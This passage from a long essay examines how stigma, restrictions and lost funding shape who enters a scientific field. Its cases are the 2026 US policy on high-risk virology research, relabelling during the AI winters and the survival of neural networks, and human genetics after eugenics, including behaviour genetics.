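- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
- recreating an eradicated or extinct agent.

Federal agencies may not fund research that meets this definition. Research that only "could potentially" lead to such an outcome needs a recommendation from a new independent review body, which must make sure the research doesn't meet the definition. An outcome counts as potential if relevant experts would expect it with "a non-trivial likelihood".

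Every scientist who applies for federal life sciences funding must decide their proposal's category and confirm the decision in writing. In uncertain cases, the scientist and a committee at their institution analyse the risks and benefits, and later prepare a plan to ensure that no dangerous research takes place. The review body should reply within 90 days if feasible. It may also audit up to a quarter of scientists' declarations that their research raises no concern.

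If a project unexpectedly meets the definition of dangerous research, the scientist must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours. A scientist who fails to recognise and report it may lose their current funding and be ineligible for federal life sciences money for up to five years. The government may also treat the violation as the employer's, which gives universities a reason to be more cautious than their researchers.

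NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps the 40 projects paused until the agency has its own requirements in place. The policy gives two deadlines for such guidance, 120 days in one passage (17 November 2026) and 180 days in another (16 January 2027). Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of rule changes last updated on 16 November, still listed the guidance as awaited and the research as paused. GAO, Congress's auditing agency, dates the suspension to June 2025, so by then it had lasted about seventeen months, more than a quarter of a five-year doctorate.

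### How much deterrence do supporters want?

Supporters of the restrictions intend them to put people off the riskiest experiments. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director, Jay Bhattacharya, welcomed the first explicit ban on research that "can significantly endanger American lives". He has also argued that funding agencies should not judge the safety of projects they want to fund. According to Reason (2025), critics had long complained that earlier policies failed to stop the most dangerous experiments. If one such experiment could start a pandemic, preventing it may be worth the loss of some useful research, and the policy succeeds when a student decides not to learn how to make viruses more transmissible.

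Opponents mainly object that the rules will deter safe research too. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thinks the government intended to "put a chill on all kinds of research" on infectious diseases, as quoted in the Society of Environmental Journalists' digest *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). She also pointed out that scientists often can't predict an experiment's result, which is why they run the experiment.

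Lipsitch shares part of this concern, although he has campaigned for stricter rules for more than a decade. He cautiously supported the 2025 order, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, but thinks agencies could apply the 2026 policy in ways that "range from too permissive to too restrictive". His agreement makes the objection to vague wording more persuasive than if only opponents of regulation had raised it.

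The policy combines a broad definition with a large penalty, and the size of the penalty helps to explain how a vague rule could deter safe research. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a laboratory values a project at 3 units more than its next-best idea and would lose 60 units if the government withdrew its funding for five years. The project is worth starting only if the chance of the penalty is below 3/60, or 5%. A scientist who saw a 10% chance would drop it. If clearer rules reduced that chance to 1%, the same scientist would go ahead, even though the penalty for dangerous work had not changed.

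A scientist can reduce the risk by declaring the project as an uncertain case and sending it for review. The main drawback is then delay. A 90-day review would be much shorter than the 29 months the anonymous applicant described, although the 90 days wouldn't include the time needed to prepare the documents. A professor with several projects can wait for one more easily than a doctoral student who has only one. Slow reviews would therefore deter newcomers more than established scientists, even if both minded the stigma equally.

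The government has tried to limit the damage to safe research. The policy does not ban the development of essential medical products, and it allows faster review in a declared emergency. In its *Request for Comment* (2026), on a draft biosafety policy released in August, NIH promises to remove "red tape for low-risk research". Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology told CIDRAP in an interview that he would rather the government invested in safer facilities and training than risk prohibiting useful research (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*).

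The rules could also shift the field toward computational research. The ban exempts purely computational work unless it involves a foreign person or institution of concern, although the White House plans to set up a group to monitor artificial intelligence in biology, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). A student who wants to study how viruses evolve may now find it easier to work with data than with live viruses.

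Fieldwork has also become harder to fund. The NIH ended a network of centres for research on emerging diseases in 2025, calling it "unsafe". Congress made the agency restore the network for at least another year, but it is not allowed to look for new viruses in wildlife, according to SEJ's *NIH Revives Network To Study Emerging Diseases, But With New Restrictions* (2026). Amy Morrison, who studies insects that carry dengue virus, thought the message inviting her back was fake. A student hoping to collect wildlife viruses would still have to find another topic or another funder.

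### Harassment and the evidence about newcomers

Virologists also face hostility from the public. In a 2022 survey by the journal *Science*, 38% of 510 researchers who had published on COVID-19 reported at least one kind of attack, from insults to death threats. The true share may be lower, since people who had been attacked had more reason to answer. The sample included researchers in other fields, and some of the attacks concerned vaccines or treatments, so the survey can't show how many virologists the lab leak dispute has affected.

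Goodrum told Undark that many of her colleagues had become reluctant to speak publicly because they feared harassment and retaliation. She said people on social media had told scientists that they should be dead, and she found it unsettling to see politicians accuse scientists of criminal intent. At a Senate hearing on 29 July 2026, the day after the new policy came out, Anthony Fauci repeatedly declined to answer questions about his handling of the pandemic, invoking his constitutional right not to incriminate himself (AP, *Fauci repeatedly invokes the Fifth Amendment in a contentious Senate committee hearing*, 2026). Fauci was the best-known American infectious disease scientist of the pandemic, and students may well draw conclusions from how politicians treated him, though nobody seems to have asked them whether they do.

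Anice Lowen, a virologist at Emory, gave the most specific account of what newcomers face. She described "soft and unpredictable" changes in what funders and reviewers expect, even when formal policy stays the same. A student may spend two or three years on a project before political events or bad press make the work harder to continue. The student then doesn't know whether a journal will publish it, and may worry about personal attacks if one does.

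Lakdawala said that virologists now avoid some experiments that may matter for public health. "I don't need to hire a lawyer or have the FBI call me," she told Undark.

This evidence is all testimony, mostly from established scientists who object to the way the government has applied the restrictions. They know the field well, but they are also trying to influence policy. The accounts don't include the number of virology students, applicants or grants, so they can't show how common such experiences are. They also leave out people who considered virology but chose something else, the group that matters most for understanding entry.

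### A political attack that cost no one a grant

Virologists have faced stigma, new rules and lost funding at the same time, which makes it hard to say how much each has mattered. Kempner's study of NIH-funded scientists helps separate the effects of stigma from those of lost funding, because the scientists all kept their grants. Many of those grants were for research on sexual behaviour, HIV or drug use. In 2003 the House of Representatives came within two votes of cancelling several NIH grants for research on sex. Later that year a much longer list of grants, drawn up by the Traditional Values Coalition, a conservative religious group, reached the NIH through Congress.

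The scientists on the list whom Kempner studied mostly changed their wording or their topics rather than their jobs. About half reworded their applications, a small-scale form of relabelling that might not change the research itself. A quarter, about 20 people, made a larger change by dropping whole topics. But about a tenth said the controversy had made them more determined to finish and publicise their research.

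The study had no comparison group. Scientists often change topics, and some of the 20 might have done so anyway, although they blamed the controversy. They might have been responding to practical risk as well as stigma. The NIH had kept paying their grants, but nobody could promise that it would fund the next ones.

The scientists in Kempner's study already had careers and usually other topics to turn to. A doctoral student who drops a topic may have to start again, and someone who hasn't yet chosen a field can easily avoid the problem by choosing a different one. Newcomers might therefore leave more often than the established scientists did. If virologists react as Kempner's scientists did, the damage will mostly be to what they study, and their number will change little.

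### The wider upheaval in American science

Any recent fall in the number of virology students would be hard to interpret, because young scientists across American biomedicine have become more pessimistic. The NIH terminated more than 2,500 grants, worth at least $3.2 billion, between March and June 2025, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS to stop funding ‘dangerous’ life sciences research*. Judges later ordered the government to reverse some of those cuts. For every project the NIH paused that year as possible gain-of-function research, it terminated more than 60 grants for other reasons.

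A survey by Azoulay and colleagues shows how much the general mood changed among young biomedical scientists. The researchers were studying how biomedical laboratories are managed when postdocs began to mention the new government's policies in interviews. In March 2025 they sent six questions to more than 13,000 doctoral students and postdocs, asking how they felt and how they had felt six months earlier. 916 people replied, and the Harvard Gazette reported their answers in *Survey of young researchers raises concerns over future of science in U.S.*

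| Answer | Six months earlier | March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Likely to stay in academia | 66% | 44% |
| Likely to stay in the United States | 93% | 72% |
| Satisfied with, or neutral about, having pursued a PhD | 92% | 76% |

People may remember the past as better than it was, which would exaggerate the fall. The researchers could check this for the question about respondents' PhDs, because about a quarter of respondents had already answered it before the end of 2024. That group's recalled answers showed no sign of this bias. A greater problem is that only about 7% of those contacted replied, and worried people may have been more likely to reply.

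The share likely to stay in academia fell 22 points within six months. Cuts to research funding and new policies on international students fit that timing much better than the gain-of-function order or the dispute over COVID-19's origin. The cuts and policies reduced the number of places, or made people expect fewer, in every biomedical subject. The fall can't be a reaction to the order, because the survey took place two months before it, and the dispute is an unlikely cause because it was already several years old.

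To measure the added effect of stigma in virology, researchers would need to compare virology students with other biomedical students over the same months. A larger drop among the virology students would still partly reflect paused grants and stricter rules. Surveying only students who had never worked on the restricted pathogens would remove some of that effect, but not all, because the 2025 pause also affected tuberculosis and antibody research.

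## Change of name and dispersal in the AI winters

After their field's promises failed in the late 1980s, researchers in artificial intelligence reworded their grant applications, as many of the scientists in Kempner's study did. Some relabelled their research, keeping their methods but dropping the name to escape stigma, and others did related work in fields that had their own names and conferences. Relabelling can protect people from a reputational shock, but it also makes the shock hard to measure, because counts of the old field exclude anyone who joins under the new name.

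### The disputed winter of the 1970s

Histories of AI often describe two winters, the first supposedly lasting from 1974 to 1980. In the usual account, it began with a 1973 report by James Lighthill, an applied mathematician, for Britain's Science Research Council. British support for AI collapsed, and funders elsewhere began to ask harder questions. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, accepts this chronology and blames the limits of early AI programs, which relied on formal logic and could not handle the complexity of real problems.

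The historian Thomas Haigh rejects the idea of a first AI winter in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (Communications of the ACM, 2023). The Science Research Council had commissioned Lighthill to justify withdrawing money from one controversial laboratory, Donald Michie's at Edinburgh. Lighthill supported work on industrial automation and on how the brain functions, and opposed only the ambitious attempt to unite the two in a science of machine intelligence.

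American laboratories also lost money for a reason unrelated to AI's reputation. After Vietnam, Congress worried about military influence over universities, and in 1973 it barred DARPA, the defence research agency formerly called ARPA, from funding work without a direct military purpose. The agency had reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world put together, and most of that money went to MIT and Stanford.

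Haigh's main evidence is membership figures for the AI group within the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the American computer scientists' society. The group grew from 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, to 3,500 by mid-1978. The ACM as a whole grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978. By then, one in eleven of its members belonged to the AI group.

ARPA gave its large contracts to a few well-connected, elite laboratories, so a shock to them did not hit the whole field. Most people interested in AI had never had that money to lose. The researchers who did lose it were also the most likely to give keynote speeches and write memoirs, which may be why the field remembers the decade as a winter.

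The comparison with the ACM may make AI look stronger than it was, because computer science was attracting students very quickly. US universities awarded 2,388 bachelor's degrees in the subject in 1970–71 and 15,121 ten years later, according to Haigh's later column in Communications of the ACM, *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (2024). Degrees therefore grew by about 20% a year, while the AI group grew by about 21% a year between 1969 and 1978. AI may only have kept its share of a booming subject, though even that is hard to reconcile with a winter.

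Joining an interest group is also a much smaller commitment than choosing a doctoral topic. A few universities trained many of the field's leaders. Haigh found seven AI textbooks published from 1971 to 1977, written by eight people who all had degrees from MIT or Stanford. Cuts at those two universities could have reduced the number of new researchers while membership of the ACM group kept rising. The membership figures also come from an American society, so they are weak evidence about Britain.

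### The expert-systems boom and a warning about names

In the 1980s companies and governments invested heavily in expert systems, programs that apply if-then rules collected from human specialists. A "knowledge engineer" interviewed a specialist, wrote down the rules, tested them on sample cases and corrected those that led to errors. The best-known example was XCON, which turned customers' orders for Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) computers into manufacturing plans. Its first version had 480 rules. DEC said XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year.

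Japan launched a national computing project, and American researchers used the fear of Japanese competition to argue for more public money. DARPA began its Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983, with a self-driving military vehicle as one of its goals. Senator reports that estimates of commercial investment in expert systems in 1985 are typically around $1 billion.

At the 1984 meeting of AAAI, the American AI society, a panel discussed whether expectations had risen too high. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) records the panellists' remarks. Drew McDermott of Yale described a worst case, which he did not think was likely, in which the big government projects failed, every start-up collapsed and sponsors stopped paying for AI research. In that case, he said, "Everybody hurriedly changes the names of their research projects to something else."

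Another panellist, Roger Schank, worried about who was joining the field. Large companies were setting up AI groups faster than universities could train people, and he had found that many of the staff had only read a book on the subject. He thought that when these groups disappointed their employers, the employers would blame AI. Schank also said science had become "the least appealing job on the market", because joining a start-up or a big company was easier than building a university laboratory. He feared that newcomers would come to believe a doctorate meant building another expert system.

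The boom of the mid-1980s is therefore a poor baseline for judging the effect of the AI winter, just as the record recruitment fair of December 2010 was a poor baseline for judging the effect of Fukushima. Some of the people who later disappeared had never been trained in AI, so losing them could even have raised the average ability of those who remained.

McDermott's worst case largely came true. DARPA abandoned its flagship vehicle project at the end of 1987 and moved its computing money towards high-performance machines. Companies that had bought expert systems to replace scarce specialists found they needed new specialists to maintain the systems, and by 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its own. Expert systems also gave unreliable answers to questions near the edge of what their rules covered.

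Much of the loss of interest in expert systems was a learning effect, because the customers who stopped buying them had learned about their real faults. Students who lost interest in building them may have been right too. The case for stigma depends on what happened to the rest of AI research, which did not share all of these faults.

### Who left and who stayed

Combined attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986, reached its lowest point around 1999 and did not fully recover until the early 2010s, according to Haigh's column *Between the Booms* (Communications of the ACM, 2024). Attendance at the main American conference held up a little longer. About 5,100 people attended in 1986 (Stone, *The AAAI-86 Conference Exhibits*, 1987), and 5,588 paid to attend in 1988 (Clancey and Mazzetti, *AAAI News*, 1988).

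Most of those people were not academics. In 1988, 8% of attendees described themselves as deans, professors or teachers, and another 14% as research scientists. The rest included engineers, managers, programmers and consultants, although some gave no occupation and the published list has no category for students. If every professor and research scientist had kept coming but no one else had, attendance would still have fallen by more than three-quarters.

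AAAI's accounts show how quickly business interest disappeared. Clancey and Mazzetti's column gives the figures for 1987, and AAAI (1993) gives those for 1992.

| Source of AAAI's gross profit | 1987 | 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| Tutorials | $594,434 | $87,283 |
| Exhibits | $380,086 | $11,093 |
| Memberships | $319,208 | $306,285 |
| Main conference | $274,690 | $75,207 |

AAAI's profit from exhibits, where companies show their products, fell by 97%. Its treasurer explained in March 1993 that industry had turned to other areas. Profit from memberships hardly changed, but the ordinary annual fee had risen from $25 to $40, so the society probably had fewer members. The treasurer also reported that membership had been falling for two years.

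Universities changed more slowly. Haigh has seen no evidence that they dropped AI courses or that established AI professors moved to other areas in large numbers. But grants became harder to get, which reduced the opportunities for graduate students and postdocs. As in US nuclear engineering, people with permanent posts mostly stayed, while there were fewer places for newcomers. Haigh gives no counts for either group, so this is a historian's informed judgement.

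Teaching may have protected AI professors. In 1991 the ACM and another professional society published a model curriculum of ten subjects for every computing student, including AI and robotics, which got only nine hours of lectures. A department that followed it needed someone to teach AI, even if that person had no grant. Students kept encountering AI during the winter, which must have helped some of them choose it later.

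In 1984 anyone with a few months' experience of AI could find a well-paid job, so an academic career meant giving up a lot of money. After the collapse eliminated those jobs, staying in a university meant giving up less, which should have made more people willing to enter research. But there were also fewer funded places, so some of them would have found no opening.

Counts of doctorates might settle how many newcomers AI lost, but the main American survey, the Computing Research Association's Taulbee Survey, has no figures by specialty from the boom. It has covered doctoral departments since about 1970 but first published graduates' specialties for 1993–94, and many departments could not say what their graduates had specialised in (Andrews 1994, *1993-1994 CRA Taulbee Survey*).

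In computing as a whole, doctorates stayed at roughly 1,000 to 1,100 a year in the early and mid-1990s, which CRA (2005) describes as a peak. *1994-1995 CRA Taulbee Survey* (Andrews, 1997) reports that the number of new doctoral students then fell by almost 25% in a single year, and suggests that students might have been reacting to the job market. Undergraduate enrolment had already fallen dramatically in the late 1980s. If an AI laboratory had fewer applicants in those years, the cause could have been a shortage of computing students rather than the reputation of AI.

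Prizes within computer science also don't isolate the effect of the winter. No AI researcher won the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, between 1995 and 2010, but none won it between 1976 and 1993 either, and that period includes the whole expert-systems boom. Two AI researchers won it in 1994, in the middle of the winter, because awards come many years after the research.

### How a new name hides newcomers

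Relabelling usually begins with a few changed words in a grant proposal or a sales brochure. According to Senator, proposals written during an AI winter avoid the term "artificial intelligence" and use synonyms such as "machine intelligence" or "automated cognition", or neighbouring terms such as "decision support" and "optimization". Companies did the same in the 1990s, when they sold programs based on encoded rules as "business logic", although Haigh describes the basic idea as the same one behind expert systems.

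Even AAAI, the AI society, marketed its 1993 applications conference to businesspeople as "Intelligent Systems at Work", though it had not decided whether to adopt the title officially. Renaming is common elsewhere too, including among eugenics journals and government AI safety institutes.

When a new name catches on, conferences, journals and jobs appear under it, and students can join without thinking of themselves as members of the old field. Data mining, the search for useful patterns in large databases, grew this way. Its annual conference began in 1995 under AAAI's sponsorship, and AAAI (1997) reported increased attendance while general AI conferences were still shrinking. The conference later became independent.

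The model of entry from earlier shows how much this can distort a count. Suppose each person can escape stigma by using a new name, at a cost of 0.9. The cost is real, because someone who drops an established name loses some readers and has to explain what they do. A person will use the new name if

stigma × sensitivity > cost of the new name

In the worked example, a stigma of 3 counts as a loss of 3 for sensitive people and 0.75 for the others. Sensitive people prefer the new name, and the others keep the old one. The field draws 750 entrants, half under each name, compared with 625 when nobody could relabel and 1,000 before the shock.

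A researcher who counts only people using the old name finds 375 and reports a fall of 62.5%, when the true fall is 25%. Because nobody who kept the old name is sensitive to stigma, the researcher will also wrongly conclude that the shock drove away every sensitive person, when they still make up half of the field.

The error reverses when the old name becomes respectable again. If all 1,000 people later enter under the old name, the count rises by 167%, while the real increase is 33%. These numbers are invented, but a similar error could affect modern statistics. AI Index (2017) found that papers tagged "Artificial Intelligence" had increased more than ninefold since 1996, compared with sixfold for computer science in general. Because 1996 fell in the middle of the winter, some of the later growth may have come from researchers returning to the name.

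Even without stigma, the number of people counted as entering AI depends on how the field is categorized. In a Taulbee Survey reported by Inside Higher Ed, 28% of new doctorates in computing and information fields were in AI or machine learning. The survey listed robotics and computer vision as a separate specialty, although the AI textbooks of the 1970s and 1980s covered vision as part of AI.

Paper titles are also an unreliable guide. Among the papers at AAAI's 1982 conference, Senator found 23 that described applications, only four of which had "expert" in the title. A search for that word would have missed the other 19, even though the label was fashionable at the time.

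Senator's counts from AAAI's conference on deployed applications are a rough test of whether people dropped the label. The share of titles containing "expert" fell from 29% in 1989–91 to 19% in 1992–96, although it was back at 31% in both 1993 and 1994. The average number of papers fell from 24 a year to 17. However, people who wanted to hide their connection with AI had little reason to present at an AI conference, so the sample would miss the most determined relabellers.

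People may also stop using a name because the technique has become ordinary. Senator explains that rule-based processing became a standard feature of Oracle and other database systems. A programmer who worked on it in 1995 would naturally have called the job database development, without any wish to escape stigma. Others were happy with the old name and kept working under it. Liebowitz (1997), in *Worldwide Perspectives and Trends in Expert Systems*, reports that three world congresses on expert systems attracted close to 800 papers from about 50 countries.

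A new name doesn't always protect a field for long. In the 1980s, promoters often used "expert systems" as a less controversial alternative to "artificial intelligence". After the collapse, references to expert systems in books fell faster than references to AI. The new name had become attached to one failed product, while "artificial intelligence" still covered many kinds of research.

### Where neural networks survived

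A neural network is a program that learns from examples by adjusting the strengths of connections between simple units. The proposal for the 1956 workshop that launched AI as a field listed neural networks as a topic. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that networks with a single layer of adjustable connections could recognise only a limited range of patterns. The leading AI laboratories favoured the symbolic approach, in which people write explicit rules for manipulating facts.

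By the early 1980s the main AI textbooks had dropped neural networks. Patrick Winston's never mentioned them, and Elaine Rich's, from 1983, dismissed them in two sentences on the grounds that no attempt had met with any success. A student who learned AI from these books would hardly have known that the approach was an option.

Researchers elsewhere kept working on neural networks, with much of the work taking place in engineering schools, often under the names "pattern recognition" and "machine learning". Networks with more layers could overcome the limits that Minsky and Papert had found, but researchers needed a way to train them. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published an influential method in *Nature*. It measures the error in the network's output and passes it backwards through the layers to adjust each connection. Rumelhart worked in a psychology department.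 Hinton had trained in psychology and in AI at Edinburgh, the university whose laboratory Lighthill's report had been meant to close.

Hinton moved from Carnegie Mellon to the University of Toronto, partly because he opposed American computer scientists' involvement in the "Star Wars" missile defence programme. Canada became a centre for neural network research. At Bell Labs, Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and others built networks that could read handwritten digits, and a manufacturer began using them in cheque-reading machines in 1996. These groups had funding and colleagues that did not depend on AI's reputation.

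AI's leaders had excluded neural networks before the field's own reputation collapsed, so neural network researchers could not have left to escape the stigma of the winter. The dates therefore don't quite fit the story of relabelling that is often told. Haigh says these researchers later avoided the name "artificial intelligence" both because the winter had stigmatised it and because they felt more comfortable away from AI societies dominated by symbolic researchers. The second reason would have applied even if AI had remained popular. People also choose names to distinguish themselves from rivals. Haigh points out in *Artificial Intelligence*, a 2023 talk, that John McCarthy had coined the field's name partly to avoid association with cybernetics and its leading figure, Norbert Wiener.

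The separation was never complete. Hinton joined AAAI's governing council in 1988, and in 1993 the society gave $8,000 to a summer school on neural networks. By the mid-1990s, students at the University of Manchester were learning about neural networks in a standard second-year AI course. But the two communities remained apart for a long time. When the chair of the main European AI conference invited machine learning specialists to help select papers in 2011, few were interested.

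Neural networks returned to the centre of AI after 2012, when Hinton and two students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, easily won a competition to recognise objects in images. By 2018, about 27,000 people were attending six of the largest AI conferences, according to AI Impacts' *AI conference attendance*. A small group of researchers had made this possible, and a count of AI researchers during the winter would have missed several of them.

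### Did the winter make AI more diverse?

Haigh argues that AI became more pluralistic during the winter because loss of faith in the dominant approaches created space for others. Two general conferences dominated the field in the 1980s, but by the early 2010s researchers were spread over about a dozen, on subjects such as robots, vision and neural networks. Judea Pearl's methods for reasoning with probabilities became standard, Rodney Brooks built robots that reacted directly to their surroundings, and others developed programs that improved by a process modelled on evolution. The leading textbook of 1995 covered several approaches, and one of its 27 chapters was on neural networks.

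AAAI's records suggest that the field had become more open to unfinished ideas. In 1984 Schank complained about a rumour that the society's conference would accept only completed work. AAAI called for innovative papers for its 1993 conference, and reviewers considered about half of the accepted papers to be work in progress. This is limited evidence, and Schank admitted that he didn't know whether the rumour was true.

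However, many of the new approaches started before the winter. Pearl was developing his networks by the mid-1980s, and the *Nature* paper on training neural networks appeared the same year conference attendance peaked. IBM had begun statistical research on speech in the 1970s. Funding during the boom also supported some work that proved useful later, including DARPA-funded research on vehicles at Carnegie Mellon. The winter may still have helped these ideas spread.

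Cheaper computers also helped the newcomers. Statistical methods need large amounts of data and processing power, and both became much easier to obtain in the 1990s. Researchers might have adopted these methods at about the same time even if expert systems had kept their reputation.

A field can also look more diverse just because its largest group has shrunk. Suppose 80 new students a year choose the dominant approach and 20 choose something else. If the first number falls to 30 and the second doesn't change, the share of students choosing something else doubles from 20% to 40%. The growth of data mining suggests that some alternatives did attract more people, but nobody seems to have counted new AI researchers by approach through the winter.

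Survivorship bias makes the winter look more productive than it was. Neural networks are famous because they succeeded. Artificial life, the attempt to simulate evolving organisms in computers, seemed just as exciting in the early 1990s, and some people considered it one of AI's three main approaches, but it faded as a unified field. Other ideas may have disappeared because the students who would have worked on them never found a funded place, so historians have no publications to compare with the successes.

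The neural network researchers could work in places such as psychology departments, Canadian universities and a telephone company's laboratory. A group whose methods were useful only within AI would have had fewer options. Even the neural network researchers, who eventually succeeded, remained marginal until the 2010s. With more money and students in the 1990s, they might have made progress sooner, although the computers of the time would still have limited them.

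South Korea could be a better test, because its AI funding and publications rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s. If Korean researchers took up probabilistic methods and neural networks as quickly as Americans did, the American winter probably wasn't necessary for the change.

The field became concentrated again despite any diversity the winter had encouraged. Senator counted two papers with "large language model" or its abbreviation in their titles at AAAI's 2023 conference and 264 at its 2025 conference. Luc Steels, Ann Dooms and Remi van Trijp, whose book on the history of AI is the subject of VUB (2026), warn that the variety of research traditions in AI is at risk.

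## Moral condemnation and who stays in human genetics

AI lost support in the late 1980s because it hadn't delivered what its promoters had promised. Some human geneticists have instead been accused of wanting to do something wrong. Better results can win back support after a failed promise, but they don't answer a moral objection and may make it more urgent. Condemnation also adds a motive for staying away that is neither an association effect nor a learning effect. A student may agree with the critics and refuse to take part, even if the jobs are good and nobody would think less of them for joining.

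### From eugenics to human genetics

Eugenics, the attempt to improve the human population by influencing who had children, lost its standing gradually. Popular accounts often date the loss to 1945, after Nazi Germany had sterilised and murdered people in the name of such ideas. *Race biology* reports that Tage Kemp, who headed Copenhagen's Institute of Human Genetics and Eugenics, detested Nazi race hygiene and began to criticise eugenics, a stance that the Rockefeller Foundation recommended in the late 1930s. The foundation had also given money for the institute. But when Kemp became a professor in about 1948, his title was still professor of genetics and eugenics.

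Nine early leaders of the American Society of Human Genetics (ASHG) also held leading positions in the American Eugenics Society, three of them while they were president of ASHG. Several ASHG presidents in the 1950s supported both voluntary and forced sterilisation of people they considered genetically unfit. These findings come from ASHG's 2023 report on its own past, *Facing Our History*, as summarised in Smithsonian Magazine's *Genetics Society Issues Apology for Ties to Eugenics and Racism*.

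Names changed gradually too. The journal *Annals of Eugenics*, founded in 1925, became *Annals of Human Genetics* in 1954 (Obasogie, 2011, *Annals of Human Genetics Does A Little "House Cleaning." Sort Of*). That March Lionel Penrose, who held the chair of eugenics at University College London (UCL), gave a lunchtime lecture called *From Eugenics to Human Genetics* (1954). He had disliked having "eugenics" in his title since taking the post in 1945, but UCL did not remove the word from the names of the chair and the laboratory until 1963, according to Cain's *Lionel Penrose on Eugenics and anti-Eugenics at UCL*. In the United States, *Eugenics Quarterly* became *Social Biology* in 1969, and the American Eugenics Society renamed itself a few years later. Penrose opposed eugenics, so for him the new name reflected a real disagreement, but others may have changed only the label.

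Human genetics did not obviously suffer from the association. *Human genetics in troubled times and places* describes its post-war recovery in Western Europe as uneven but surprisingly rapid, helped by generous funding in many countries. Many of the newcomers were doctors. In France, paediatricians led the field because inherited disorders were replacing infections and poor nutrition as the main causes of death in childhood. In Britain, doctors who treated adults joined as well. *Origins of human genetics* dates the emergence of clinical genetics to around 1959, when scientists discovered chromosome abnormalities that explained known conditions.

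These doctors had new tests, patients who needed them and money to pay for the work, which were good reasons to enter the field whether or not eugenics had been condemned. Condemnation may have made medicine a more attractive home for the field than population policy. But eugenics lost its standing over decades, so no single year separates those who entered before its condemnation from those who entered after.

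Historians disagree about how much the field changed. In the usual account, eugenics was a false science that held back the study of human heredity until more honourable scientists defeated it. Comfort (2012), in *Science of Human Perfection*, argues instead that Mendel's laws of inheritance entered medicine through eugenics. In Comfort's view, the wish to improve the population has always accompanied the wish to relieve individual suffering, and some parts of genetic medicine today, good and bad, can't be distinguished from parts of early eugenics.

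Daniel Kevles's *In the Name of Eugenics* (1985) gives more weight than Comfort does to the break with eugenics. Kevles separates an older eugenics, full of race and class prejudice, from a reform movement whose members rejected that prejudice, and follows geneticists' efforts to free the study of human heredity from both. The two historians differ partly in emphasis, since Kevles called Comfort's book "rich and important" in an endorsement reproduced by the bookseller Powell's. The overlap in leadership supports Comfort's case for continuity in people, but the evidence for continuity in ideas is more mixed, because a doctor who advised worried parents in 1965 might share the eugenicists' interest in preventing disease and reject everything they had said about race and compulsion.

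The stigma has lasted. In 2021 Britain's Genetics Society asked historians to examine its links with eugenics after critics accused its journal of defending the eugenic work of the statistician R. A. Fisher, according to *Eugenics and the Genetics Society*.

### Jensen's article and the reaction

Behaviour genetics is the study of how genes influence traits such as intelligence, personality and mental illness. It took shape in the 1950s and 1960s. Panofsky, a sociologist who has studied the field, told the history of science magazine Distillations that the scientists who shaped it were "very chastened" by eugenics. One of the field's founding volumes described research on race as "procedurally difficult, politically dangerous, and personally repugnant". Some early researchers studied the senses and reflexes of animals, which had little to do with social policy.

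In 1969 Arthur Jensen, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, argued in an article that extra teaching for disadvantaged children had failed because differences in IQ were mostly inherited. He also thought it reasonable to suppose that genes contributed to the gap in average scores between black and white Americans.

The second claim doesn't follow from the first. Heritability is the share of a trait's variation within one population that is associated with genetic differences, and it depends on the environment. New Scientist's *Reaping the whirlwind of Nazi eugenics* (2014) gives the example of tomato plants, whose height is highly heritable in a uniform greenhouse and less so in a partly shaded field. If one greenhouse has good soil and another has poor soil, heritability can be high in both even though the soil causes the whole difference in average height between them.

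Jensen took his message to congressional committees, and newspapers covered the dispute on their front pages. *The Cyclical Return of the IQ Controversy* (Serpico, 2021) describes how some critics attacked Jensen's use of genetic data, while most attacked the social consequences of his message. Several researchers suffered personal abuse. Prominent scientists, including Francis Crick, signed a petition defending the freedom to study heredity and behaviour.

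The Genetics Society of America, with about 2,600 members, tried to settle the matter. In the first draft of a statement, its committee wrote in capital letters that there was "no convincing evidence" of a genetic difference in intelligence between races. It also noted that unfounded theories had once been used to justify sterilisation laws in 31 states. Members asked for changes over about three years, and each version was more impartial and less informative. The society published the final text in 1976, only in its own journal, and it had little influence. The historian William Provine blamed the members' naivety about ethics and the lack of publicity. Serpico read their letters and thinks they understood the ethics well enough but weakened the statement until it was of little use. It would have given little help to a student who wanted to know which parts of behaviour genetics other geneticists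 trusted.

### Why behaviour geneticists closed ranks

*Misbehaving Science* (2014), by Aaron Panofsky, explains why behaviour genetics has remained controversial. Critics tended to denounce the whole field rather than particular studies or people, so its members came to "circle the wagons", a phrase quoted in the *Medical Anthropology Quarterly* review of the book. Even left-leaning researchers protected colleagues whose views they found distasteful, because they feared for the whole field.

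Defending one another made it harder for behaviour geneticists to criticise one another. They had trouble telling helpful criticism from hostile attacks, and came to value scientific freedom more than social responsibility. Some left the field. In an interview for UCLA Luskin's *Aaron Panofsky Explores Controversies in "Misbehaving Science"*, Panofsky says the affair turned a cooperative field into "an archipelago of mutually distrusting groups". But in *Field Analysis and Interdisciplinary Science*, Panofsky (2011) found that the groups still collaborated often, cited one another and used similar methods. They differed mainly in whose approval they wanted, since most members cared more about recognition in psychology, psychiatry or genetics than in behaviour genetics itself.

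This account implies that if critics condemn everyone in a field equally, a cautious researcher suffers as much as a reckless one and can escape only by leaving. Someone who enjoys a public fight, however, gets attention from the condemnation. In the choice model, stigma therefore makes the field less attractive to the cautious researcher and may make it more attractive to the provocative one. Once colleagues habitually defend anyone under attack, a provocative newcomer also risks less trouble from inside the field.

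### Evidence on who left and who joined

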